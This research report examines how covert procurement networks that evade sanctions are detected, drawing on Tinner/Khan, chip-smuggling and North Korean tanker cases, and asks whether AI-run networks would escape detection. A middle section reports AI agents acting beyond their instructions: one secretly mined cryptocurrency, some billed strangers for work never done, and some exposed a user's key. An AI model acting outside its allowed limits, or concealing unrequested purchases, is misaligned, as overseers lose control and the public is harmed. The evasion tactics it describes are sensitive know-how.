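# Would covert procurement by AI-run networks still be detected? The role of human error, greed and defection

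## What covert procurement networks are and how they get caught

A covert procurement network is a group of people, companies and accounts that obtains controlled goods while hiding who will use them. Many of these networks buy for governments. The US Treasury's *2026 National Proliferation Financing Risk Assessment* (2026) lists North Korea, Iran and Russia among the main threats to the United States, with Chinese individuals and firms playing a growing part as facilitators. The goods are often ordinary-looking "dual-use" items, such as electronics, radios and machine tools, that have both civilian and military applications. A network can last for years. US prosecutors allege that four Chinese nationals used front companies to move American electronic components to organizations tied to Iran's military from May 2007 until at least July 2020.

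Investigators have often got into such networks because somebody filled in a form wrongly, used the same address twice, took a bribe or decided to talk. If AI systems did most of the work, investigators might lose some of these ways in and keep others, depending on which steps of a purchase still required people.

### One order from start to finish

Suppose a state missile workshop wants a precision spindle, the rotating part that holds the cutter in a metalworking machine. The steps in this fictional order follow real cases.

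The workshop is the end user, meaning the body that will use the goods, as distinct from the company that orders them. Two kinds of law stop it from buying directly from the American firm that makes the spindle. Export controls require a licence to send certain goods or technology to certain countries, users or uses. In the United States the Commerce Department administers them, and they also cover re-export, so they still apply if a spindle sold lawfully to one country is then sent to another. Sanctions forbid dealings, including payments, with listed people and companies and sometimes with a whole country. The workshop is on a sanctions list, so American firms may not sell to it and American banks may not handle its money without special permission.

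The workshop's purchasing officer therefore turns to a front company in a port city two countries away, a firm that trades, or appears to trade, to hide the real buyer. A shell company, by contrast, has little or no business of its own. The company register lists a local director, but the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the firm, is the purchasing officer's cousin. American banks have to ask corporate clients who their beneficial owners are, and investigators can obtain the answers through the courts. This helps less than it could because the US Treasury assesses that the main networks rely mostly on companies registered abroad, some of them in places where ownership is easy to disguise.

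The front company then asks the manufacturer for a quotation. From this point it needs a cover story about who is buying the goods, what for and where they will go, and the story has to stay consistent across every document and conversation. In this example, the story is that a repair shop for printing machinery needs a replacement part. *Algorithms of Evasion* (Arnold, 2026), a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, reports that Iranian purchasing agents commonly sent dozens of enquiries to Western manufacturers while posing as buyers in places free of controls. Other buyers use a real firm's name. In a drone-parts case that US prosecutors brought in April 2025, the defendants allegedly wrote from an email address containing a misspelled version of an Emirati company's name. The misspelling was apparently deliberate, but a careful recipient could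 still have noticed it.

Before shipping, the manufacturer asks for an end-use statement, a signed declaration of who will use the spindle, where and for what purpose. The front company names the repair shop. This puts the cover story in writing for the first time, and an investigator can compare it with other documents years later.

When a front company pays a supplier, it has to go through banks, which run know-your-customer checks on a client's identity and ownership before and while serving it. The front company's own bank is supposed to know who is behind the account. But the dollars usually also pass through a "correspondent" bank in the United States, which holds an account for the foreign bank and does not generally examine that bank's customers. In the drone-parts case, three Emirati shell companies allegedly paid a Chinese supplier through such accounts.

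A freight forwarder, a firm that arranges transport for others, then books the spindle to the port city and onward. Moving goods through a third country like this is called transshipment. The forwarder may know the network's purpose, or it may be an unwitting participant, a person or firm that does a task for the network without knowing what it is for. According to the US Department of Justice, Eleview, a Virginia company, sent about 52 shipments to Russia through an entity in Kazakhstan that advertised its ability to deliver to Russia.

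Customs officers mostly check documents because, as Arnold notes, inspecting the goods themselves is often impractical. False documents can therefore get a great deal past them. In a case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's advanced AI chips, the US Department of Justice describes shipping documents that misstated both the goods and their recipients. A container that left Long Beach, California, in December 2023 was declared as holding a refrigerator but held weapons, and it reached North Korea. Officers do stop some shipments. US customs detained 200 military-grade radios that a Spanish buyer meant to send to Russia through a forwarder in Latvia.

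If the spindle gets through, a driver collects it and a technician at the workshop installs it. Investigators may still discover the network after delivery if they find something the end user has built. In December 2024, US prosecutors charged two men over a Swiss front company that obtained American components for Iranian navigation systems. According to the US Treasury, a drone with one of these systems had killed three American service members that January.

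Along the way, the order has gone through a salesperson, a bank's compliance officer, a forwarder's clerk, a customs officer and a driver. Each encounter is a human contact point, a step where the network must deal with a person, inside or outside it, who could notice something and report it.

### Four human failings

Faulty paperwork is the most obvious way for the spindle order to fail. By the time the part ships, the cousin has produced a company registration, an end-use statement, invoices and shipping documents, all of which have to agree. Arnold argues that the people behind evasion networks have a limited capacity for handling paperwork, and that errors are a common reason they get caught. One error can also expose more than one scheme. United Nations investigators found several mistakes in the registration of a ship called the *Koti*, which led them to previously unknown evasion networks.

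Reused identifiers can expose a network even when every document looks flawless. Suppose the cousin sets up a second front company and, to save trouble, gives it the first one's telephone number. That number is now a shared identifier, which is an address, telephone number, email account, director or device that links two supposedly separate companies or identities because it appears in both. Neither company's file reveals the link on its own, so investigators compare companies to look for shared identifiers and shared service providers.

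Greed, including bribery, holds a network together but also exposes it. A buyer relies on the seller's greed when it offers more than any ordinary customer would pay. Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese, British Nationals Offered Millions to Buy Controlled Goods for China* (2025) describes an indictment of two people who, in some cases, allegedly offered more than double the market rate for items such as military jet engines, drones and cryptographic devices. An offer that large may win over a corrupt seller, but it also makes an honest one suspicious. Payments to accomplices carry a similar risk, because unexplained money makes a clerk easier to find.

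Defection is a participant's decision to inform on the network, whether for money, from conscience or under legal pressure. The forwarder's clerk, facing charges over another shipment, might tell prosecutors about the spindle order in return for a lighter sentence. Perfect documents and fresh telephone numbers don't protect against this, because the clerk already knows about the order.

Undercover sales, in which officers or informants pose as suppliers or brokers to a suspected buyer, exploit more than one of these weaknesses. They succeed only when someone in the network wants the deal and trusts the wrong person. The US Treasury recounts how a leader of the Yakuza, the Japanese crime syndicates, sought surface-to-air missiles from an American undercover agent posing as a weapons trafficker. He also offered uranium to the agent's supposed contact, an Iranian general. He pleaded guilty in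 January 2025. Whether an AI buyer would be better at telling a real supplier from a false one is a separate question.

### Detection that needs no lapse

Some routes to detection would work even if nobody in the network made a mistake, overpaid or talked. An intelligence agency may intercept messages between the workshop and the front company, or customs officers may open the crate. The manufacturer may refuse the sale because the spindle is far more precise than any printing press requires. It may also sell only to users whose premises it has visited, in which case the order can fail even if the cover story is perfectly consistent.

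The boundary is less clear in practice, because an interception may succeed when somebody uses an insecure telephone, and an inspection may follow a tip. In the case of the radios, the US Treasury reports that customs officers detained the shipment but does not say what drew them to it, so the case could count as a success for inspection or for an informant. Public accounts of prosecutions often describe the offence in detail but do not explain the first clue. They also cover only the networks that were caught. A count of known cases would therefore be a poor measure of how much detection in general owes to human failings, even if it were a good measure of what has worked in court.

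### What an AI-run network would be

An AI-run network is a procurement network in which AI systems do the planning, correspondence, paperwork and payments, and few or no people know its purpose. This differs from a human network that uses AI as a tool. Arnold similarly distinguishes AI-assisted evasion, in which AI helps with single tasks such as forging a document, from AI-enabled evasion, in which it runs a whole scheme autonomously. He finds that AI has so far mostly strengthened existing methods, but he expects more autonomous schemes to follow.

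Such a network could come about in two ways. In the first, a state or criminal group hands the work to AI. The missile workshop still needs its spindle and the purchasing officer still knows why, but software does what the cousin did. That leaves fewer accomplices who could defect, and the paperwork no longer depends on one tired person. But the intent is still human, and a person is still waiting for the delivery.

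In the other, an organization's AI systems buy things that no human in charge has asked for. A company might let AI agents, systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own, handle its purchasing, and the agents might order controlled equipment in pursuit of some goal and disguise the order. No human would be in on the secret, so none could defect. But the company's accountants, managers and security staff would have the best chance of noticing, and most of them would have no reason other than embarrassment to keep quiet.

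As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that AI ran a covert procurement network of either kind from end to end. Recent prosecutions still concern people. In October 2026, the US Department of Justice announced charges against a man over microelectronics that allegedly went to Russia through a front company in Hong Kong (*Russian National Arrested and Extradited to New York*, 2026). That month, federal agents also arrested the owner of a California technology company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of controlled servers to China (US Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling*, 2026). The absence of an AI case is weak evidence that no AI-run network exists, because a network free of human failings would be the least likely to reach court if those failings matter as much as investigators think. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental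 body that sets standards against money laundering, looked at AI-enabled evasion in 2025 and called the subject "too nascent to draw conclusions". RUSI's *Beware the Robots* criticizes this as a lack of forward thinking.

There are, however, partial examples of AI agents acting without being asked, though none involved controlled goods. An agent called ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency without instructions while a research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was training it, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). A firewall issued alerts. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*, the researchers at first took the alerts for a conventional security incident and connected them with the agent only after comparing the alert times with its training records.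 Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI agents that used outside websites to help one another with their tasks. Some of that traffic was visible on a university's public statistics page, where the agents had also exposed a user's access key.

Agents with money to spend have been no more discreet. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven agents $300 and a computer each, told them to make as much money as possible and let them run for 72 hours. One billed strangers a total of $12,431 for work it had not done. Another sent so much unwanted email that a recipient complained in public. Financial pressure may make such conduct more likely. In the simulations in *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues, 2026), businesses run by agents often went bankrupt, and the pressure to recover losses could change which tools the agents chose. The available tools included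 harmful options such as dark-web activity. These agents acted outside their instructions or beyond what anyone had in mind, as an agent making an unrequested purchase would have to, but they showed little sign of being able to hide it for long.

The main question therefore has to be answered from indirect evidence. Case histories show which failings exposed networks run by people, and surveys and probability models help to estimate how often secrets come out through insiders. Observations of sanctions evaders who already use AI show which tasks they have handed over to it. Trials of AI agents give some evidence on whether they make telltale mistakes of their own, keep to a cover story or report their operators, though the results date quickly as models improve. A study of a marketplace where AI agents hire people suggests what work software still cannot do alone. Tests of other detection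 methods help to show whether networks could still be caught if the human failings disappeared.

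## Case histories: participants who turned, took money or dealt with undercover agents

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, ran a procurement network for nearly three decades. A family of Swiss engineers who worked for him changed sides and helped the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) close it in 2003. Their defection is a good test of how much defectors contribute to investigations, because governments had already been collecting intelligence on Khan since 1975.

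### The Tinners' work for Khan

Khan learned his trade in Amsterdam at Urenco, a European consortium that developed technology to enrich uranium for power stations. *Fallout*, Collins and Frantz's history of the CIA's pursuit of him, describes how he left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied designs for centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium. He also had a list of Urenco's suppliers, and he bought from the same firms for Pakistan's bomb programme. From 1987 he sold to other countries, first Iran and later North Korea and Libya.

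The list included Friedrich Tinner, head of exports at the vacuum-valve maker VAT. He left the firm after American officials told its chief about his dealings with Khan, according to Neue Zürcher Zeitung's *Christoph Blochers Geheimmission in Amerika* (2019). In 1982 he founded his own company and increased his trade with Pakistan. His sons Urs and Marco had joined the business by 1997, when the Libyan order arrived.

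Libya wanted a complete plant with 10,000 centrifuges, which meant making or buying about a million parts, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023). Urs Tinner moved to Dubai in late 1999 to oversee the centrifuge work and later advised a factory in Malaysia that machined many of the parts. The Tinner family bought aluminium forms in Singapore, turned them into components in Malaysia and Switzerland, and shipped these to Turkey for assembly, according to research by David Albright and Paul Brannan summarized in Swissinfo's *Lessons not yet learned in Tinner nuclear case*. The goods then went to Dubai, where a company the family controlled posed as the end user, and from there secretly to Libya. At least one Swiss manufacturer made parts without knowing exactly what they were for.

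### How the CIA recruited the family

A CIA case officer followed Urs Tinner to Dubai. Collins and Frantz, who drew on travel records and the family's files, write that he won Urs over with "sweet talk, money, and veiled threats". The officer's leverage was presumably that he knew Urs was helping a dictator to build a nuclear weapon. Money was also short. Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case*, report from the family's trial in 2012 that Khan's right-hand man, B.S.A. Tahir, had been slow to pay. The judges concluded that the Tinners cooperated mainly because they feared the consequences of refusing and wanted the money.

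Accounts differ on when this began. Urs was recruited in 2000, according to a New York Times report relayed in Dawn's *Swiss family used to thwart N-supplies, says NYT*. Collins and Frantz say the whole family was spying by the end of 2002. Albright (2008), in *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs*, thought 2003 most likely and found no good evidence that Urs had given substantial help before then. At the trial, Friedrich testified that he alone made the first contact and brought his sons in afterwards, but the court also heard that Urs had contacted the agency in 2003, according to The Local's *Swiss family freed in Libya nuke case* (2012).

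The most certain date is 18 June 2003, when the Tinners had a $1 million contract with Big Black River Technologies, a front company set up by the CIA. The agency questioned all three Tinners in a hotel in Liechtenstein from 16 to 25 June. According to Collins and Frantz, the Tinners named suppliers, both knowing and unknowing, in a dozen countries and explained how false invoices had covered the shipments. They denied any part in the deals with Iran and North Korea.

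The CIA did not trust the Tinners. While they were at the hotel, a team entered Marco's office and then, on the night of 21 June, his flat, and copied everything on his computers. Neue Zürcher Zeitung says the aim was to collect incriminating material to force the family to cooperate. Collins and Frantz describe the copying as a check on what the family had already told the agency, and as a condition of the payment. The dates partly support the second account, because files copied on 21 June could not have been used to force the family into a contract dated three days earlier, though they could still have helped to keep the Tinners cooperating afterwards.

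### The BBC China and the end of Libya's programme

On 4 October 2003, the BBC China, a German-flagged cargo ship on its way from Dubai to Tripoli, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy. By one account, which RUSI repeats, American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted. US military trucks took five containers to a guarded warehouse. The containers held thousands of centrifuge parts from the Malaysian factory.

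In a 2009 Swiss television documentary, Urs Tinner said that he had told the CIA about the delivery and had sabotaged equipment so that it would fail on first use, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss man secretly helped CIA in nuclear sting*. Other accounts support parts of this. Swiss prosecutors said there was evidence that the Tinners had tampered with the Libyan parts, according to Southeast Missourian's *Court finds 3 Swiss guilty of aiding nuclear ring*. Arms Control Wonk's *Urs Tinner* (2006) cites the journalist Ron Suskind, who wrote that the CIA timed the seizure to coincide with Urs's departure from Malaysia with his personnel file and a hard disk of technical drawings. It also cites a 2005 report in Der Spiegel that both items had disappeared from the factory.

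The tip about the ship is plausible, but it rests largely on the word of people who had a reason to claim credit for it. Urs was facing prosecution when he spoke, and a record of service to the CIA was his best defence. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Eli Lake’s New Report and the Inadvertent Conflation of Sources* warns that people have often exaggerated the family's role, frequently with the family's encouragement. At the trial, the Tinners refused to give details that would have let the judges assess the value of their help. Container numbers could also have come from shipping records.

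The written evidence has gaps that nobody is likely to fill. In November 2007 the Swiss government ordered the destruction of everything investigators had seized from the Tinner family, including plans for nuclear weapons. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the parliamentary committee that oversees Swiss intelligence, judged the order disproportionate in *Fall Tinner* (2009). Copies of the most important papers later turned up in an archive, and the prosecution went ahead. But the investigating magistrate never saw the one binder that covered the family's work with the CIA. All three Tinners pleaded guilty in 2012 to helping Libya's nuclear weapons programme.

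The events after the seizure are better documented than those that led to it. Washington and London kept quiet about the ship and used it in their talks with Libya. RUSI points out that physical evidence let them show how much they knew without revealing all their sources. On 19 December 2003 Libya publicly gave up its weapons of mass destruction programmes. The ship was probably not the only reason. In *Intelligence on Iraq's WMD*, an official British review, Butler (2004) thought it likely that the invasion of Iraq that year had accelerated a policy change already under way in Tripoli.

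Khan confessed on Pakistani television in early 2004, received a pardon and spent several years under house arrest. Some of his associates panicked. One of the text messages between two alleged middlemen, Gerhard Wisser and Johan Meyer, read "They fed us to the dogs."

### What governments knew without the Tinners

The Dutch security service suspected Khan in October 1975 and planned to arrest him. Senior Dutch officials objected, and the CIA advised the Dutch to watch him instead so that it could see what kind of buying network Pakistan was building. In March 1979 the American embassy in Bern asked the Swiss government to stop Swiss firms from supplying Pakistan's nuclear programme, and other documents in the Swiss archives name Friedrich Tinner's employer. According to Neue Zürcher Zeitung, Switzerland went on approving disputed exports. By 1988 the CIA had heard about Khan's deals with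 Iran, but it doubted that Iran could develop a nuclear capability.

Collins and Frantz write that by the spring of 2003, American and British agencies had tracked shipments to Libya and slipped sabotaged equipment into the Libyan and Iranian programmes. Butler's review treats the exposure of the network as a triumph for the intelligence agencies, but it covers only cases that intelligence had helped to expose.

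So governments did not need a defector to learn that the network existed. For most of the time it operated, they lacked the will to stop it, because they wanted to keep watching, to protect their own exporters or to keep Pakistan as an ally against the Soviet Union. The Tinners added detail. The CIA believed that it would have only one chance to shut the network down, and it wanted to identify every supplier and customer first. Even with insiders on its payroll, the agency did not stop every shipment. The cargo on the BBC China was the fourth from the Malaysian factory.

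If an AI system had done Urs Tinner's job of overseeing production for Libya, the CIA would have had nobody to befriend, pay or frighten at that point in the network, unless the system had reported its operators. The agency would still have had the tracked shipments, almost thirty years of intelligence on Khan, and other people to approach, including Tahir, the factory's staff and the Libyan officials waiting for the goods.

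The Tinners did not tell the CIA that they had designs for nuclear weapons, and its officers found out only when they looked at Marco's files. An AI system that ran the production and correspondence would probably keep extensive records too, and a copy of them might reveal things that a human source would hide. But the officers knew which flat to enter because they had been dealing with the family, and they knew it would be empty because they had invited its owner to a hotel. When Swiss investigators seized the Tinners' computer files in 2004, the files were encrypted and difficult to decipher. Without a human source, investigators might not find the right machine or be able to read its files.

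### Buyers who may be dealing with the police

Investigators can use undercover sales against a network without first recruiting a member. A recent American case appears to be an example, although the public account does not confirm this. Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and April 2025, Cui Guanghai, a Chinese national, and John Miller, a British national living in the United States, tried to buy military equipment for a client in China who wanted to take it apart and copy it. The two men allegedly offered more than double the market rate. Both are presumed innocent.

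According to Export Compliance Daily, Miller first asked an unnamed person in the United States about a "Christmas wish list" of military hardware. In March 2024 he asked this person to switch to a chat mode that deletes messages soon after they are read. The indictment still includes what the men said afterwards. That September, Cui allegedly offered $50,000 for a Stinger anti-aircraft missile and $2 million for an air-defence radar. By the spring of 2025 they were seeking an encryption device. Cui wired $3,500 of the deposit from a Los Angeles bank account and paid the rest in cash. Police in Serbia arrested both men on 24 April 2025.

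Export Compliance Daily's account does not identify the counterparts as informants or undercover officers, but some details suggest that they were. During the negotiations, one of them reminded the two men that they had no export licences and could get into "serious trouble". An ordinary smuggler has little reason to give a customer that warning, but somebody working with the police has a strong one, because a buyer who carries on after hearing it can hardly claim ignorance later. The vanishing messages suggest the same, because their contents most likely reached the grand jury through the person at the other end, who could have saved them or described them to investigators.

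If software had done Miller's job, the same approach could still have worked, because an undercover agent can deceive an AI buyer too. The AI would have to get the encryption device from somebody, who could be a federal agent. It might also run into an agent sooner than Miller did, because software can easily write to hundreds of suppliers, and every enquiry gives another person the chance to call the authorities.

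An AI buyer might be better at spotting a false seller. It could check every detail of the seller's story, and it would not get carried away by the prospect of a fortune, as Miller seems to have been when he called the deal "the holy grail for us". But suspicious buyers also miss genuine deals. In October 1990 Khan made a genuine offer to sell his nuclear expertise to Saddam Hussein, who was building a bomb, but Saddam did not take it up because he feared an American trap. An AI buyer that turned away every seller it could not verify would often make the same mistake, since real black-market sellers also hide who they are. The threat of undercover sales would then obstruct the network even if it never fell for one.

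However, investigators would get less out of a successful operation. They could not offer the software a lighter sentence in return for names, and a warning about licences would prove little about the intentions of a human operator who never read it. Investigators would be left with the messages, the bank account and the delivery address. Cui allegedly paid partly in cash and said he had "guys in LA" who could take risks, which would have given investigators some people to follow, but an AI buyer that paid only by electronic transfer would leave them fewer.

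### The chip cases

In the prosecution of a Florida group, evidence of money and goods matters more than anything a participant told the police. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes charges against four people accused of sending Nvidia's advanced AI chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They bought the chips through Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never did a property deal. According to the indictment, 400 chips reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Officers stopped two further exports, one of ten supercomputers and one of 50 separate chips. More than $3.89 million was wired from China to fund the scheme.

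As with the Russia-bound radios, the official account does not explain how the officers learned of the last two exports. Software in charge of the purchasing could probably have avoided the most obvious weakness, which was that property firms rarely need supercomputers. It could also have written more convincing contracts than the fake ones prosecutors describe. It would have had more trouble disguising the transfers from China, and the machines would still have had to cross a border.

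A related investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, shows more of the manual work. Its central figure, the Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* also describes charges against two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. Gong's workers allegedly removed Nvidia's labels from chips in American warehouses and replaced them with those of a nonexistent company. Yuan allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the mislabelled goods and agreed that they would be told not to mention China. When the authorities detained some of the equipment, he allegedly discussed what story might get it released.

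Software could have done much of what prosecutors say Yuan did, including finding the inspectors, sending their instructions and writing the story for the authorities. The warehouse workers and inspectors would still have handled the chips, and any of them could have become a witness. Some instructions also reveal the purpose, whether a person or software sends them. An inspector told not to mention China, for example, learns that the goods are going there. Warning helpers to keep quiet therefore gives them something to report, but without a warning they may talk innocently to the wrong person.

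### Greed and bribes

The Tinners could be recruited because they wanted money. Judges in their case heard evidence that they had received 25.6 million Swiss francs, 22.5 million of it from Tahir. When those payments became unreliable, a million dollars from the CIA looked attractive. Partners may also cheat one another. The former CIA director George Tenet recalled that his agency believed Khan had charged Libya $100 million, but when Americans mentioned this figure to the Libyans, they said they had thought the price was $200 million. Software doing the Tinners' work would not have taken a commission or resented unpaid invoices.

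Greed can also keep a buyer's agent negotiating when he should walk away. Miller, who stood to earn a large markup, allegedly kept negotiating after the warnings about the law. An AI agent has no profit to lose by walking away, but it might be just as persistent if firmly instructed to obtain the goods.

Bribery should work differently, because it involves someone whose job is to stop the shipment. An honest customs officer can report the offer, and the authorities can then let the deal proceed under their control. A corrupt officer who takes the money also gains evidence against the person who paid. If investigators later ask about the money, that evidence is the most valuable thing he can offer them. However, no public account of the Khan, Cui and Miller, or chip cases describes an investigation that began with a bribe, so these accounts don't support the idea that bribery provides the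 first clue.

If an AI system offered the bribe, the officer could still report it or trade what he knew for leniency. He might not be able to name anyone, or even know that he had been dealing with software, but he could tell investigators which container he had agreed to let through and which account the money came from.

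## Case histories: faulty documents and reused names, addresses and accounts

Investigators can search other records for a container number or an account number, such as one a corrupt customs officer might give them. If the same number is linked to a second company, they can look into that company without help from an informant.

### From one slip to three companies

Suppose the cousin in the spindle order now runs three front companies. Harbour Tools bought the spindle, Eastgate Bearings buys bearings, and Lantern Trading buys the machine's electronic controller. No investigator has heard of any of them. Then somebody at the spindle maker calls the repair shop named in the end-use statement and learns that it has never ordered a spindle.

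An investigator now knows that one company, Harbour Tools, has a false document. She searches the company register for its telephone number and finds that Eastgate Bearings uses it too. Eastgate's director, a local man who signs papers for a fee, is also the director of Lantern Trading. She has reached Lantern in two steps, even though its documents are perfect and it shares nothing with Harbour Tools.

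If every company had its own telephone number and director, the investigator could not use either to connect them. The false statement would still expose Harbour Tools, but she could not trace the other companies through the company register. The orders would still be linked, because the spindle, the bearings and the controller fit the same machine, go to the same workshop and are paid for with the workshop's money. To see this, she would need sales, shipping and bank records from several countries, and she would have to notice that three orders from apparently unrelated companies belong together.

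Shared details are also weak evidence when they are common. *Inside the U.K.’s China-Linked Shell Company Factory* (Yue, 2026) describes a unit beneath a viaduct in East London that was the registered address of nearly 10,000 companies. Those companies form almost 50 million pairs, most of which probably share only the firm that handles their post. A telephone number that only two companies use is much better evidence.

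A larger network has more chances of being exposed. Suppose any two of its companies have a 5% chance of sharing a traceable detail. In a network of ten, each company would then have an average of 0.45 links to the other nine (9 × 0.05). An AI system that made shared details ten times less likely would cut this to 0.045. But Arnold expects AI to automate most of the work of creating and managing shell companies, so networks might grow, and with a hundred companies the average would be back at about 0.5. These figures are invented, and AI might reduce mistakes by far more than a factor of ten, but a network that uses AI to expand could still lose much of what it gains from making fewer mistakes.

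### Carelessness, cost and necessity

Some clues come from carelessness. A new telephone number costs almost nothing, but the cousin reused the old one to save trouble, much as some North Korean IT workers reuse the invented personas under which they apply for jobs. Other clues arise because directors and bank accounts are hard to replace. Few people will agree to be a director who signs anything, and a new account means another round of know-your-customer checks, so the network reuses the ones it has. The rest are unavoidable, because the workshop needs that particular spindle, the spindle has to travel there, and somebody has to pay for it.

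AI most directly threatens clues from carelessness. Arnold writes that software can already generate registration details that make many shell companies look unrelated, though it may repeat patterns of its own. AI should only partly reduce clues from cost. It makes letters and websites cheap, and an invented person may pass as a shareholder, but a factory or a ship costs as much as before. Clues from necessity should change least, although software might find a less conspicuous route or a more plausible buyer.

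These reasons are often hard to tell apart. A trader may keep an old email address because he is lazy, or because his customers know it and he would lose business by changing it. The same doubt arises in the case Arnold uses to show how clerical errors expose networks.

### The Koti

In December 2017, the Panama-flagged tanker Koti met a North Korean ship at sea, in breach of UN sanctions. The UN Panel of Experts, which investigated such breaches, reported that the Koti left Yeosu in South Korea and then used its tracking transmitter only selectively, for four days and later for another five (United Nations, 2018). Two other tankers had done much the same around their own meetings with North Korean ships that October.

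The panel then traced the Koti's ownership. A Panamanian company owned the ship and leased it to a company registered in Samoa, which claimed to have leased it to a third company just before the meeting. The registered operator was a fourth company, Harmonized Resources, in the Chinese port of Dalian. When the panel asked about this, the owner called the entry an error and "corrected" it by registering itself as the operator. But correspondence showed that Harmonized Resources had obtained the official identification numbers for both the owner and the ship's safety manager. Its contact person, Lu Tiehe, had been involved in an earlier case, and the panel called him an associate of a man linked to two such cases. Lu still used the email address of a shipping company from that time. He denied any contact with the other man.

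Judging by the published text, the Koti is a poor example of a clerical mistake, although Arnold's claim that registration errors exposed unknown networks rests on this account. The entry that named Harmonized Resources was probably accurate, the owner called it an error as an excuse, and it led to people the panel already knew. Arnold joined the panel in 2019 and may know more than the panel published.

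Harmonized Resources is a better example of reuse because its email address linked it to an older company. An AI system would probably have given it a new address, making the link harder to find. Replacing Lu would have been more difficult if the network needed his experience and contacts. In the related tanker cases, the panel noted that North Korea still relied on trusted foreigners.

Those cases also contain clearer slips. A company registered in Hong Kong was supposed to receive the oil that two of the tankers carried. Its address was in Singapore and matched that of another company, which had the same director and sole shareholder and sent all the emails about the shipments. Software could have kept the two companies' details separate, but transfers at sea would still have required fenders, the cushions that keep two hulls from colliding. The charterer of one tanker obtained three large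 fenders for the length of the charter, which the panel treated as evidence that it had planned such transfers all along.

Sayari's *Understanding DPRK Ship-to-Ship Transfers Using Public Records* follows the Koti's trail a little further, starting from the company that had allegedly leased it. That company owned another tanker, managed by Vanguard Shipping, which had also managed a ship that transferred oil to North Korea. This is the same two-step search as in the example, but the link is weaker because Vanguard managed 16 vessels, and two of its clients need not have known each other. Vanguard also denied knowing about the activities of a third tanker connected with it. Sayari could not establish who was responsible for the Koti, because Liberia and the Marshall Islands disclose so little about their companies.

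### Coal with the right stamps

The panel's North Korean coal cases are a clearer test of whether better paperwork would have helped, because many of the false contracts and certificates came with authentic stamps and verification documents. According to its papers, the ship Kai Xiang loaded at the Russian port of Nakhodka on 31 August 2017, but a satellite image showed it loading at Nampo, in North Korea, that day. The Bai Mei 8's papers also listed Nakhodka as the loading port, but its own crew list showed that the crew had joined the ship at Nampo.

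The crew list was a careless mistake, and an AI system that compared every document in the file would have caught it. The satellite image was a consequence of the trade itself, because a ship had to go to North Korea to collect the coal. Switching off the transmitter didn't solve the problem, since a gap in the signal is itself a reason to look. The Hua Fu's transmitter was off from 2 to 7 September, and its papers listed a Chinese port as the source of its coal, but according to the panel the ship had not visited that port on the stated date.

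But somebody has to look for this evidence. The panel still obtained a picture of a transfer made in the dark in January 2018, but saw the transfer as a sign that North Korea was adapting. A satellite can follow a ship full of coal much more easily than a spindle in a crate, so for small goods the equivalent evidence would have to come from customs inspections or from the manufacturer visiting the user.

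### Karl Lee's changing companies

Li Fangwei, a Chinese businessman better known as Karl Lee, had professional-looking documents long before AI could write them. *Karl Lee's Network Lives On* (Krzyzaniak, 2023) describes him as a major supplier to Iran's missile programme from 2006 until at least 2014. In April 2009, New York prosecutors charged Lee and his company LIMMT with 118 counts of falsifying business records.

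King's College London's *Li Fang Wei and LIMMIT* (2013) explains how LIMMT got its money. After the United States put the company on its sanctions list, Lee and his colleagues kept changing its name and bank accounts, and their emails show that they did this to avoid detection. Banks' screening software compares the names on a payment with those on the list. A new name matched nothing, and six large American banks processed payments for the network. The orders and invoices looked genuine and carried five different letterheads besides LIMMT's own. AI could have produced the names faster, but people were already getting past the banks' checks with little effort.

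King's College London recommends checks that would have worked better. One of Lee's alleged Iranian customers used the same post office box as a company the United Nations had listed in 2008 as a front for Iran's missile programme. A new box would have removed that link cheaply. LIMMT was also allegedly negotiating to buy 400 gyroscopes, which are useful for guiding missiles, although its business was metals. Software could have created a company that appeared to deal in instruments, but a supplier who knew what gyroscopes are for would still ask who needed 400 of them.

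By 2018 researchers could find the network again from open sources. *Karl Lee, where is he now?* (Liu, 2018) draws on Chinese court records, classified advertisements on business websites, company registers and commercial trade data. The officers and owners of Lee's companies kept changing, but the central people, the factories and the companies' Chinese names stayed the same. Foreign banks might easily have missed that the Chinese names were unchanged, since one graphite company used at least two English names. Lee's relatives and associates served as sales representatives, lawyers and shareholders. Some shares were in the name of a dead woman who Liu believes was Lee's mother.

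Most of these clues seem to exist because Lee had few people he could trust. He used his family, and when he needed another shareholder he apparently used his mother's name. An AI system could invent shareholders who were not related to him. The court records, however, came from lawsuits that Lee's companies filed in 2015 and 2016, around the time the United States seized his money there. The companies sued Chinese suppliers that had refused to complete sales, in some cases after export control officials had stepped in, and claimed damages for lost profits. Liu thinks they may have been trying to recover their losses. An AI system instructed to recover money might also have sued.

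Lee's office is harder to explain. Liu gave two likely locations for him, one of them a suite in the Yuexiu Building in Dalian. OpenSanctions, a database of sanctioned people and companies, lists the same suite as LIMMT's address. Moving would not have been difficult for a man who changed company names so often. Lee may have been careless, or he may have seen no need to hide from foreign researchers while he was safe from arrest at home.

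*Dispatched* (Arterburn 2018), a study for the research organization C4ADS, traced the ownership of all 691 Russian people, companies and organizations that had official permission to hire North Korean workers between 2015 and 2018. On paper their ownership was scattered, but they shared names and clustered at a limited number of addresses. Much of this hiring was legal at the time, so they may have had little reason to avoid such overlaps. People in old cases may therefore have reused details mainly because they had little need to be careful, and human networks could remove some of these overlaps without help from AI.

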